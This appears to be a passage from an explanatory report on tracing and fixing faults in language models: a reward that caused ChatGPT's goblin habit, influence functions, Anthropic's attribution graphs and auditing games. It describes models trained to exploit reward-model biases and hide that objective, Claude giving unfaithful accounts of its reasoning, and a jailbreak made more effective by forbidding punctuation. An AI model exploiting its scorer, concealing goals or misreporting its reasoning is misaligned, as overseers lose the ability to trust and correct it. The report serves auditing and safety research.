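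Earlier work had found that models misaligned by different datasets shared almost the same misalignment direction. Li and colleagues confirmed this for datasets of advice, but not for insecure code. When they removed an Olmo model's own misalignment direction after training on bad medical advice, its misaligned answers fell from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the direction taken from a copy trained on insecure code instead raised them to 15.3%. A team therefore can't assume that a direction published for another model will help with its own faulty one, even if both models started from the same weights.

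*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) attributes misalignment to excessive training. Only 2 of the 12 open models in that study became misaligned consistently, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Vetter and colleagues produced misalignment in all four of their much smaller models, so the disagreement may come from the choice of data or from what counts as consistent. In most cases, the models in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* learned the intended task before they became misaligned, and stopping early avoided misalignment while keeping over 90% of the performance on the task. To stop early, a team has to save copies of the model during training and test them, but it doesn't need to inspect activations.

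## Finding the source of ChatGPT's goblins in the training data

OpenAI found the cause of another fault by counting words and auditing training rewards, and its published account doesn't mention reading the model's activations. ChatGPT had started to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures often in its metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT used "goblin" 175% more often and "gremlin" 52% more often after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025.

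No benchmark had revealed the change. Users complained that the model addressed them in an oddly familiar way, so OpenAI checked its responses for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. The figures didn't look alarming at the time. A serious search for the cause began only after GPT-5.4, when mentions of creatures became much more common.

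### From a word count to a reward

The first clue came from splitting ChatGPT's traffic by setting. Users could choose a personality, which added instructions to the text the model reads before each conversation. The "Nerdy" personality told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. It accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Dividing the share of mentions by the share of responses gives a relative rate for each group:

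Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7

all other traffic: 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.34

The rate was therefore about 78 times higher in Nerdy responses than in the rest.

This ratio alone doesn't show that training was the cause. People who want a nerdy assistant may ask more questions about fantasy games, and instructions to be playful may lead any model to mention goblins sometimes. But the mentions had become more frequent from one release to the next, so OpenAI's researchers suspected that training was reinforcing them.

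In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same task, an automatic reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. If they had compared answers across tasks, goblins could have seemed to earn high scores only because they appeared in easier tasks. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

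OpenAI doesn't report how many datasets there were or how much higher the scores were. If creature words made no difference, outputs containing them would score higher in about half of the datasets by chance. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with higher scores in 16 of them. A result of 16 or more would happen by chance about 1.3% of the time. That would be weak evidence if the researchers had checked dozens of reward signals, because one of them could reach that level by chance, as a few voxels did in the dead salmon. The same percentage across hundreds of datasets would be overwhelming evidence.

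The comparison also can't separate the word's effect on the score from the effect of the surrounding style, since an answer that mentions a goblin is probably playful in other ways too. Replacing "goblin" with a duller word and rescoring the answer would isolate the word's effect, but OpenAI doesn't describe such a test.

### How the habit spread

The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet goblins also appeared without them. The researchers tracked how often goblins appeared with and without the instructions during training, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rate with the instructions went from 1 in 100 answers to 4 in 100, the rate without them might go from 1 in 8,000 to 4 in 8,000. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from answers with the instructions to answers without them, much as training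 on bad car advice can change a model's answers about money.

Reusing the model's own answers for supervised fine-tuning made this worse. The reward favoured playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, so the model mentioned goblins more often. Some of those answers then became fine-tuning examples, which taught the model to mention goblins even where no reward favoured it. The researchers searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples with goblins and gremlins. The same habit included raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were justified.

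GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality and still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. This is good evidence that the habit no longer depended on the instructions. To measure how much of the habit came from the reward, OpenAI would have had to train a second model, identical except for that reward, and it reports no such run.

### Two temporary fixes and two lasting ones

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking's mentions of goblins dropped. Removing the personality did not change the model's weights, and a third of all goblin mentions had come from conversations that didn't use it.

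For future models, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. Both changes were needed because training on old answers could preserve the habit after the reward was gone, and the reward would keep producing new goblins even if the old examples were filtered out. These changes deal with the cause, but the account gives no goblin rate for a model trained after them, so it doesn't show how well they worked.

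The fixes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone knew the cause. OpenAI's employees noticed the model's references to goblins and other creatures as soon as they tried it in Codex, and the company added an instruction to the prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which bans mentioning a list of creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". The instruction became public on GitHub before OpenAI had explained it, and it appeared twice in the prompt, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*. OpenAI later published a command that lets users remove it. The instruction only suppresses the fault, which is still in GPT-5.5's weights.

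### Why counting was enough

A program could count mentions of goblins in OpenAI's logs, which recorded the personality setting, in training answers with their reward scores, and in fine-tuning data. Each comparison of counts narrowed the search, so OpenAI could find the source without interpreting the model's activations, the method its researchers had used a year earlier for misaligned answers.

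The airline's invented refund rule is much harder to trace this way. "90 days" can also occur in correct answers, so a person or another model would have to judge each answer before anyone could count the errors. Flattery and faulty reasoning require the same kind of judgment. An airline that rents its model from another company can use its own logs to find out which questions lead to the invented rule, but it can't trace the rule any further because it can't see the rewards or the training data.

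Even OpenAI, with full access, started training another model with the fault between the first word count and the discovery of the cause.

### Scoring training examples by their influence

When there is no word to search for, a developer can try training data attribution, which scores each training example by how much it contributed to a given answer. The most direct method is to remove one example, retrain the model and see whether the answer becomes less likely. For a million examples, that would take a million training runs. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result from the trained model alone:

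influence of example z on answer q = g(q) · H⁻¹g(z)

Here g(z) is the gradient of the loss on training example z with respect to the model's weights, and g(q) is the same gradient for the answer q. If the two gradients point in similar directions, a training step that makes z more likely also makes q more likely. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse reduces an example's influence in directions where changing the weights would sharply increase the loss on the rest of the training data.

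Suppose a model has two weights and gives an answer whose gradient is (2, 1). Training example A has the gradient (1, 0), and example B has (0, 1). Without the Hessian, A scores 2 and B scores 1. If the curvature is 10 for the first weight and 1 for the second, including the Hessian lowers A's score to 0.2 and leaves B's at 1, which makes B the more likely source of the answer.

For a model with 7 billion weights, H has 49 billion billion entries, so nobody computes it exactly. The crudest approximation leaves H out, while a better one, K-FAC, builds it layer by layer from much smaller matrices. Both still require computing a gradient for every training example to be scored.

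The formula also assumes that the trained weights are at a minimum of the loss, although developers usually stop training before reaching one. And it estimates the effect of removing only one example at a time. If 5,000 examples contain goblins, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, even though together they cause the habit.

### Testing influence scores by retraining

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether influence functions find the right examples. They trained pairs of small GPT-2-type models, one on a full collection of texts and the other on the same texts without the sentences containing a particular grammatical construction or fact. If only the first model got a test item right, the removed sentences were probably responsible for its success, so a good method should rank them near the top.

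The results depended heavily on what the researchers were looking for. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked training sentences contained the construction. For reflexives such as "himself", at most 30% did, and for facts at most 35%. The baseline, a search formula called BM25, ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. It found the reflexives perfectly and matched the best influence method on word order in questions, but did worse on the remaining tests.

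These rankings used the difference between an example's influence on a correct sentence and on an incorrect one. Without this comparison, the method worked about as well for facts but not as well for reflexives. The airline's engineers could make a similar comparison between the invented rule and the real one.

Facts were difficult to trace for a more basic reason. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one half of the fact, such as Paris without France, and only 19% mentioned both. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." The retraining suggests that these rankings reflect models' reliance on indirect evidence rather than a failure of the method. Judging by the accuracy figures, the full model knew about 660 of the 3,221 facts that Wikipedia supported well. A model retrained without the sentences that mentioned both halves, and without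 many that mentioned only one, still knew about 400 of those 660. So removing every text that links an airline to a 90-day deadline might not stop a model from stating that deadline.

Results for larger models are also mixed. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study by Ruis and colleagues (2025) of models with 7 and 35 billion weights. In that study, documents that supported a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases. Chang and colleagues (2025) found that BM25 was better than their own influence method at finding texts that state a fact. That test favors BM25, because a text can state a fact without being where the model learned it. Still, a text search takes far less computation, so it makes sense to start with one.

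*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that one kind of attribution may give an incomplete picture, and that someone could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make. Retraining is a better check, but it takes a lot of compute even for research on grammar: about 5,700 GPU-hours in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026).

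### Searching for a concept instead of an answer

Influence functions often pick out training examples that share wording with the answer, which helps little if the fault is a general tendency. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the gradient of the answer with the gradient of v·a, where a is an activation and v is a concept's direction, taken from a probe or a sparse autoencoder. The scores then estimate, for instance, which examples made the model more "evil" rather than which made one evil sentence more likely.

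They tested this on four fine-tuning datasets that can cause emergent misalignment, each half harmless and half bad. They ranked the examples, removed the most influential ones, retrained the model and had another model rate how evil its answers were. With Qwen2.5-7B, their method worked best on all four datasets. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds, about as long as with ordinary influence functions.

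A much simpler method, the vector filter, computes v·a for each training example and needs no gradients. It took 57 seconds and did about as well as influence functions in many of the tests. If the time grows in proportion to the number of examples, scoring a million would take about 16 hours instead of 13 days. But the filter also flags examples that resemble what the model would have written anyway, and training on those changes the model little.

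This is a promising use for a concept direction, because the team only needs it to sort the data, not to steer the model, and can read the top-ranked examples before deleting anything. But half of the examples in these datasets were bad, and finding a few hundred bad examples among millions would be harder.

### Training a fault away without finding its source

Developers can also train a fault out of a model without addressing its cause. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 do this for ten faults, including sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), deception, hallucination and compliance with jailbreaks. Each agent read earlier research, wrote a training program and applied it to an open model with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights, using one GPU for about 30 minutes. A separate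 program scored the result on three to five benchmarks, and the agent tried again. The rules banned benchmark data and answers written by stronger models.

The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. But the improvements were partial. On sycophancy, the best method achieved 26.4% of the possible improvement.

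Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 safety researchers for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea each time. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and each winning method was the best of roughly 150, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether agents or humans are better at research.

Most of the 1,601 methods were ordinary training. Supervised fine-tuning made up 56%, and another 28% trained the model to prefer better answers over worse ones. About a quarter used the model's internals, including the 24% that added activation steering. The winning method for sycophancy steered a copy of the model away from a sycophantic direction, then trained the original to imitate the copy. This put the correction in the weights, so the finished model needed no steering.

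Further runs on sycophancy give a rough idea of how much this helped:

| What the agents could use | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, public data only | 6.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, any permitted data | 4.5% |
| The same, plus imitation of a frozen copy of the model | 18.7% |
| Any method, including steering | 26.4% |

Imitating a copy of the model produced most of the gain, even without steering. Chen and colleagues think steering was the main reason for the last 7.7 points, but each result comes from a single run. In a related experiment on the same fault, repeating a run changed the result by more than the differences they were trying to measure, so steering's contribution is uncertain.

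The training also made the models worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check for lost abilities missed this decline because it rejected only drops clearly larger than sampling error. Using several benchmarks also proved essential. When the agents used only one benchmark to improve resistance to prompt injection (instructions hidden in the data a model processes), they achieved 70.9% of the possible improvement on that benchmark but 2.0% and −11.9% on two others.

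In an early test on a production model, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets, that version scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research of this kind can look convincing and still contain serious undetected errors, because many of its tasks are hard to supervise. Chen and colleagues limit their claims to faults that a benchmark or an automated audit can measure. The goblins would not have met that condition in November 2025, when OpenAI learned of them from users' complaints and one researcher's hunch.

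## Following one answer through Claude with attribution graphs

Reward audits and influence scores can show where in training a fault came from, but not how the finished model gets from a particular prompt to a particular answer. In ordinary software, a programmer would find this out by stepping through the code. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published two papers on a similar method for language models. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains how to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of the intermediate steps between a prompt and one token of the answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

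### From a prompt to a graph

Polysemantic neurons would make such a graph hard to read. SAE latents are easier to read, but an SAE only rewrites the activations at one point and doesn't approximate the computation that follows. A transcoder takes the same input as a feed-forward network and learns to predict that network's output, using a few active latents from a large dictionary.

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one:

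a(l) = JumpReLU(E(l)·x(l))

ŷ(l) = D(1, l)·a(1) + D(2, l)·a(2) + … + D(l, l)·a(l)

Here x(l) is the residual stream at layer l, a(l) contains the strengths of the latents that read from the residual stream at that layer, and ŷ(l) is the predicted feed-forward output. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. Training adjusts the matrices E and D so that the predictions are accurate and few latents are active. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

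Replacing every feed-forward network with these predictions gives a replacement model. Small errors accumulate from layer to layer, so the replacement often behaves differently from the original. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement gave the same most likely next token in only 50% of test cases. The test left out tokens that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence, because those are too easy.

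For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore build a corrected copy of the model. At every layer and token, they add an error term equal to the difference between the real feed-forward output and the predicted one. They also fix the attention patterns and the divisors in the model's rescaling steps at their values from the original run. These corrections guarantee that the copy produces exactly the same output as the original, even for a network with random weights, so the match is not evidence that the copy reaches the answer in the same way.

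The corrections make the direct effect of one latent on another easy to calculate. If latent s has strength a(s), its edge to latent t is

edge = a(s) × w(s, t)

where w(s, t) is the combined weight of all direct routes from s to t. The total input to t is the sum of its incoming edges. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin" when a prompt asks for the capital of the state that Dallas is in. Suppose a latent for Texas has strength 3 and a weight of 0.4 to a latent that promotes the word "Austin", and a latent for naming a capital has strength 2 and a weight of 0.5. They contribute 1.2 and 1.0. If an error term adds another 0.8, the total input is 3.0, and the graph can't explain more than a quarter of it.

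Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. If the matrix A contains the relative strengths of all direct edges, A² contains those of all two-step paths, and

A + A² + A³ + …

adds up every route between two nodes. Keeping only the nodes with the most influence on the output typically reduces their number tenfold, while the share of the behaviour that the graph explains falls by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes can remain. People then label the latents by reading texts on which they are active, and group similar ones by hand. The researchers tried to automate the grouping, but no method worked well enough.

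The last step is to test the graph on the original model. In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas latents and activated latents for California, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then output "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model first computes the state and then its capital, although the graph also contained a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin".

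Some of these tests give stronger evidence than others. The researchers usually change a whole group of latents at once, often to the negative of their original strength, and choose the layer where this has the largest effect. Their procedure also guarantees some of the predicted effects on other latents. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trust changes in the model's output most.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

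Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and traced how it reached its answer, 95. They found two main routes that run in parallel. One works with approximate sizes, and its latents for "about 36" and "about 60" lead to a latent for sums near 92. The other works only with last digits. Its latents for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a latent for that pair, which leads to one for sums ending in 5. Together, the routes give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

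The latents for pairs of digits work like entries in a memorised addition table. The model has to recognise particular pairs first and combine them into a sum afterwards, because a single latent cannot pick out a sum such as 5 directly from the two operands. Before the threshold is applied, a latent's input is one number that depends on the first operand plus another that depends on the second. Suppose this input were positive for every pair that sums to 5, including 1+4 and 2+3. The inputs for those two pairs have the same total as the inputs for 1+3 and 2+4, so at least one of these last two inputs must be positive too. The latent would then wrongly respond to a sum of 4 or 6.

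Interventions mostly confirmed the two routes. When the researchers suppressed the latents for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98. The approximate size was still right, but the last digit was now that of 9+9. By the same logic, suppressing the latents for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, because 6+6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

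Addition is unusually easy to study because researchers can run all 10,000 sums of numbers below 100 and plot when each latent is active. They had previously mislabelled several latents by relying on ordinary text examples. For instance, they thought the latent for the pair 6 and 9 recognised sums ending in 5. Nobody can list every possible input for a latent about refunds or refusals, so similar mistakes there would be harder to notice.

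The same latent is also active outside arithmetic exercises. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose volume numbers count from 1959, it helps the model predict the year 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the latent for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. An engineer who disabled the latent to correct a wrong sum could therefore introduce wrong dates into citations.

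### Asking the model how it got the answer

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it had added the two numbers. Claude described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. When they traced the answer again in this longer conversation, they found the same parallel routes as before rather than the method Claude had described.

They attribute the difference to training. A model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, most of which describe the schoolbook method. But it learns to do arithmetic because training strengthens whatever computation gives the right answer, and no text describes that computation. If the airline's engineers ask their assistant why it promised refunds for 90 days, it will probably give the kind of reason a person might give, and the engineers will have no more grounds to trust that reason than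 the original answer.

Reasoning that a model writes out before its answer can mislead in the same way. In one example, Claude had to calculate the cosine of 23,423, which it can't do reliably without a tool, and multiply the result by 5. The user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The graph showed that Claude got its value for the cosine, 0.8, by dividing the user's answer by 5. In another example, the user suggested no answer, and Claude claimed to have used a calculator it didn't have. For an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the graph matched the written steps.

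An engineer could also have caught the first case without a graph. Lindsey and colleagues changed the user's suggested answer, and Claude's reasoning arrived at the new answer each time. In the square-root problem, Claude always ended with the correct answer. Varying a detail of the prompt takes much less work than making a graph, but someone has to suspect that detail first. The graph also didn't show why Claude used the hint at all.

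### A familiar name and an invented paper

Before chat training, a language model continues text whether or not it has the facts. When Claude 3.5 Haiku ran without the chat format, it completed a sentence by giving "pickleball" as the sport played by "Michael Batkin", an invented name. In a chat, it replied that it was sorry but had no record of him.

The graph for the apology contained a group of "can't answer" latents, which the chat format activates, so declining seems to be the default. Latents for unfamiliar names strengthen this group, while those for known people and known answers suppress it. When the question was about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" latents were weak or inactive, and Claude said "basketball". When the researchers activated the "known answer" latents for the question about Batkin, Claude named a sport, seemingly at random.

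This arrangement can fail when the model recognises a name but doesn't have the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Several of the "known" latents from the Jordan question were active, though more weakly. Suppose the chat format adds 5 to the input of a "can't answer" latent, which becomes active when its input exceeds 1. If recognising Jordan subtracts 6, the total is −1 and Claude answers. If the weaker recognition of Karpathy subtracts 4.5, the total is 0.5, which is still too low for Claude to decline. When the researchers strongly suppressed the "known" latents, Claude eventually declined.

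The same mechanism might explain an invented refund rule. The airline's name and the idea of a refund deadline are both familiar to the model, so it may answer even if it never learned the deadline. But the graphs cover only a few questions about people, and a model can also invent a rule by misreading a policy page in its prompt.

Lindsey and colleagues changed activations during individual runs and left the weights alone, so they did not produce a lasting repair. Their experiments suggest why one would be difficult. When they suppressed the "known answer" latents in the question about Jordan, Claude sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical", so weakening those latents permanently could spoil correct answers. Activating the latents for unfamiliar names was not enough to make Claude decline to answer that question. Most interventions also had to be much stronger than the latents'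 normal activity, which the researchers take as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

Galeone and colleagues' latent for unfamiliar names likewise failed to increase refusals in Gemma 2-2B. The lasting change in Claude came from ordinary fine-tuning, which originally trained it to decline. A developer could extend that training with more examples of familiar names and unknown facts. This doesn't require the graph, though the graph can help identify which examples to collect.

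### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even in those cases the graphs show only a small part of what the model computed.

The fixed attention patterns are one of the main reasons. A graph shows what information attention moved between tokens, but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". Researchers already know that models continue such a text by using attention to find the earlier "Aunt" and copy the word that followed it. The graph, however, shows only that the model outputs "Sally" because "Sally" occurred earlier. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that the model answers B because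 of the letter B in the prompt, but not how it picked out 1945.

Attribution graphs don't show why attention selected one line of a document over another. This is a serious limit for customer support, where assistants often copy from a document. If the policy page allows 90 days for exchanges and 30 for refunds, and the assistant tells a customer that refunds are allowed for 90 days, the graph may trace "90" to the page, but the engineers need to know why attention selected the exchange line.

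Error terms can also hide the cause. They feed into the graph but have no inputs of their own, so a trace that reaches one stops there. When Ameisen and colleagues traced Claude's refusal of a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term. The transcoder had probably been trained on little text like it. Unusual inputs often cause faults, so error terms may block the trace in the cases an engineer most wants to understand.

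A standard graph includes only active latents, but a fault may occur because a latent stayed off. The researchers found the "can't answer" mechanism by comparing prompts about a known and an unknown person. An engineer would likewise need to compare the failing question with a similar one that the assistant answers correctly.

The graph may also describe steps that the original model doesn't take. Ameisen and colleagues checked this by disabling latents in the original model and measuring the effect on other latents. The graph's influence scores matched the ranking of these effects fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same changes in the original model and the corrected copy, and found that the effects pointed in similar directions one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8). The differences grew considerably over further layers, so a long chain of steps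 in the graph is less trustworthy than a short one.

When the method works, researchers usually need one to two hours to see the overall picture, and checking it can take longer. Anthropic says that understanding the circuits takes a few hours even for prompts of tens of words. Each graph covers one output token for one prompt. At two hours each, tracing 20 wrong refund answers would take 40 hours and, at the researchers' success rate, would yield a satisfying explanation for about five. Results from different prompts are also hard to combine. For example, Claude completed twelve different prompts with "during", but no single latent was active for all twelve.

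Despite these limits, one trace led to a prediction about behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues studied a trick prompt that got Claude to begin answering a dangerous request before it refused. The graph linked the refusal to the start of a new sentence, so they guessed that forbidding punctuation would delay the refusal. Doing so made the trick somewhat more effective. The graph did not show the main mechanism, which again ran through attention, but a developer could still use such a result to write better safety tests.

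### Tracing on open models

Engineers outside Anthropic can't trace Claude, but they can use the method on models whose weights are public. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced a free library for this, *circuit-tracer*, and a website hosted by Neuronpedia for exploring the graphs. The library calculates a graph's edges, displays the graph and lets users test what they found by setting latents to chosen values.

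Building an attribution graph requires a model that already has transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training them takes about 210 hours on one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, for Gemma 2 2B and 3,844 hours for the 9B version. They suggest that simpler transcoders, which imitate one layer at a time, or even plain neurons can still give useful results. However, simpler transcoders produce longer paths. On one prompt about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 3.7 steps with single-layer transcoders and 2.3 with cross-layer ones. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it may merge steps that the model takes separately.

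### Words the model is ready to say

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For any activation, it lists the words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, next or later in the text. It gives less detail about each step than an attribution graph but is much quicker to read.

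The method improves on the logit lens, which assumes that every layer uses the same format as the last. The J-lens first translates the activation h at layer l into the format of the last layer:

J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

scores = softmax(W·norm(J(l)·h))

The derivative measures how a small change at token t affects the last layer at the same or a later token t′. The researchers average it over token positions and a thousand prompts to get J(l). On a single prompt, the derivative also reflects how the model is using a concept in that context, and averaging leaves the model's general tendency to put the concept into words. If J(l) were the identity matrix, the result would be the logit lens.

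Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the patterns that combine a few of these word directions. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the J-lens showed "halfway" and "done", though neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer. On other prompts, it showed signs that the model had detected a bug in code it was reading or instructions planted in search results.

The J-lens can help engineers separate two problems that look the same in a model's output. Suppose a coding assistant doesn't mention a bug. If no related word appears in the lens, the engineers may need a better model or more context. If a word like "error" does appear, asking the assistant to list its doubts may be enough. The lens doesn't show how a word got there, but it covers every token and layer of a conversation at once, so engineers can use it to choose which token to spend hours tracing.

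The J-space may also help explain why Claude gave a false account of how it added. According to Gurnee and colleagues, models can report and reason with the small set of representations in the J-space, but most processing happens outside it. Anthropic's summary lists recalling simple facts among the tasks that don't involve the J-space. When the researchers prevented Claude from using it, Claude still conversed normally but lost its more complex reasoning. An invented refund deadline that comes from simple recall might therefore not appear in the J-lens, so an empty reading wouldn't rule out that the assistant made it up.

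The lens has technical limits too. Its basic form finds only concepts that fit into a single token, and its results are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues describe it as approximate and incomplete. They borrow the term "global workspace" from a theory of human consciousness but take no position on whether models have experiences. *J-Space*, an explainer published on Hugging Face, also concludes that the result doesn't settle that question. It reproduces a small example on an open model, and Neuronpedia hosts J-lens readings for other open models, so engineers can try the method without access to Claude.

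Gurnee and colleagues also used the idea in counterfactual reflection training, which trains a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupts it and asks it to reflect. The model's behaviour improved even in conversations without any interruption, although they had not trained it on ethical behaviour directly. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in the J-space during those conversations, and removing them largely undid the improvement.

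An airline could try the same with its assistant by training it to say, when interrupted, that it must check the policy page before naming a deadline. Unlike a steering vector, this change would stay in the weights. To be worth using, the training would have to reduce invented rules more than fine-tuning the assistant directly on conversations in which it checks the page, without making the assistant refuse questions it can answer.

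## Auditing models for planted flaws

Engineers usually can't check their explanation of a real fault against the true cause, because nobody knows what it is. Programmers face a similar problem when they want to know how good their tests are. One solution is mutation testing, in which they deliberately put a bug into a working program and see whether any test fails. An auditing game applies this idea to language models. One team trains a fault into a model, and other people, who don't know what it is, look for it with whatever tools the rules allow. The organisers then compare the answers with the planted fault.

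### A model trained to exploit its scorer

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic asked four teams to investigate a model with a hidden objective. The objective was to exploit the biases of reward models, even where this made the model's answers worse. Reward models are networks that score answers roughly as a human rater would, and developers often use them to train chat models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later comparison of auditing tools, reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

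Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same fault in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. They first trained it on invented documents claiming that reward models have 52 biases, such as favouring film recommendations and numbers with needless decimal places. They then collected several answers to each of many ordinary prompts, counted the biases each answer exploited, and trained the model to prefer the answers with the highest counts. Finally, they trained it not to reveal its objective when questioned.

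The second step left out five biases, but the model began to exploit those too, although it knew them only from the documents. This suggests that one objective produced many separate habits, so an auditor who reports only the needless decimal places has not identified their cause.

After the last step, automated questioning almost never got the model to mention reward models, so the researchers examined its internals with an SAE that someone else had trained on the original Llama. They looked at the 20 latents most active on the token marking the assistant's turn. One of these was also active on the invented documents about biases and wherever the model exploited a bias, such as when it added a country's population in brackets or urged the user to vote. In the original Llama, this latent responded mainly to scientific and technical text, so a label based on that model would have been little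 help.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues knew what the flaw was before they looked, and they aren't sure that this latent would have led an auditing team to it. The result is still encouraging because their SAE was ready-made, whereas Marks and colleagues had used one trained on the faulty model's own activations and data.

### Replacing the human teams with AI agents

People can play an auditing game only once, since afterwards they know the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), AI agents replaced the human teams, so researchers could repeat the game. The agent could chat with the faulty model, search its training data by meaning and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixed on an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%.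 If attempts were independent, at least one of just four agents would succeed 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴), so pooling may lose some correct findings.

Anthropic found that interpretability tools and data search were both key to winning the auditing game, so it is hard to say how much the interpretability tools would achieve alone. The training data contained documents about the biases the model exploited, which makes searching the data a strong baseline. The researchers also developed their agents on the same game, so the success rates may be too high for other faults.

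### Thirteen sets of tools on 56 models

A tool that works on one hidden objective may fail on others. For AuditBench, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues therefore planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, invented citations, a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and code written only to pass the listed tests. They planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 40,000 documents describing the behaviour, and others from 3,000 conversations demonstrating it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They then used either a milder or a stronger form of training to stop the models from confessing, which gave four versions of each behaviour, or 56 models in total. According to their announcement, the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts before this concealment training and about 2% after the stronger form.

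The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model being audited, and in most conditions it had one other tool. At the end it named ten possible behaviours, and the attempt counted as a success if any of them was right. This rule is generous, because a real team that received one true finding and nine false ones would still have to work out which one was true.

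| Tool besides ordinary chat | Needs activations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion, with prompts from a helper model | No | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | No | 53.2% |
| Setting the first words of the reply, with a helper | No | 51.6% |
| None | No | 35.5% |
| The same three methods without a helper | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated tester | No | 30.9% |
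| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The researchers tested five tools that use activations: two kinds of steering, an SAE, the logit lens and an activation oracle, which answers questions about activations in plain language. After the milder concealment training, these tools raised agents' average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models, but on conversation-trained models the rate was about 34% with or without them. After the stronger concealment training, agents did worse with these tools than without them, by 3.5 points on one group of models and 3.8 on the other.

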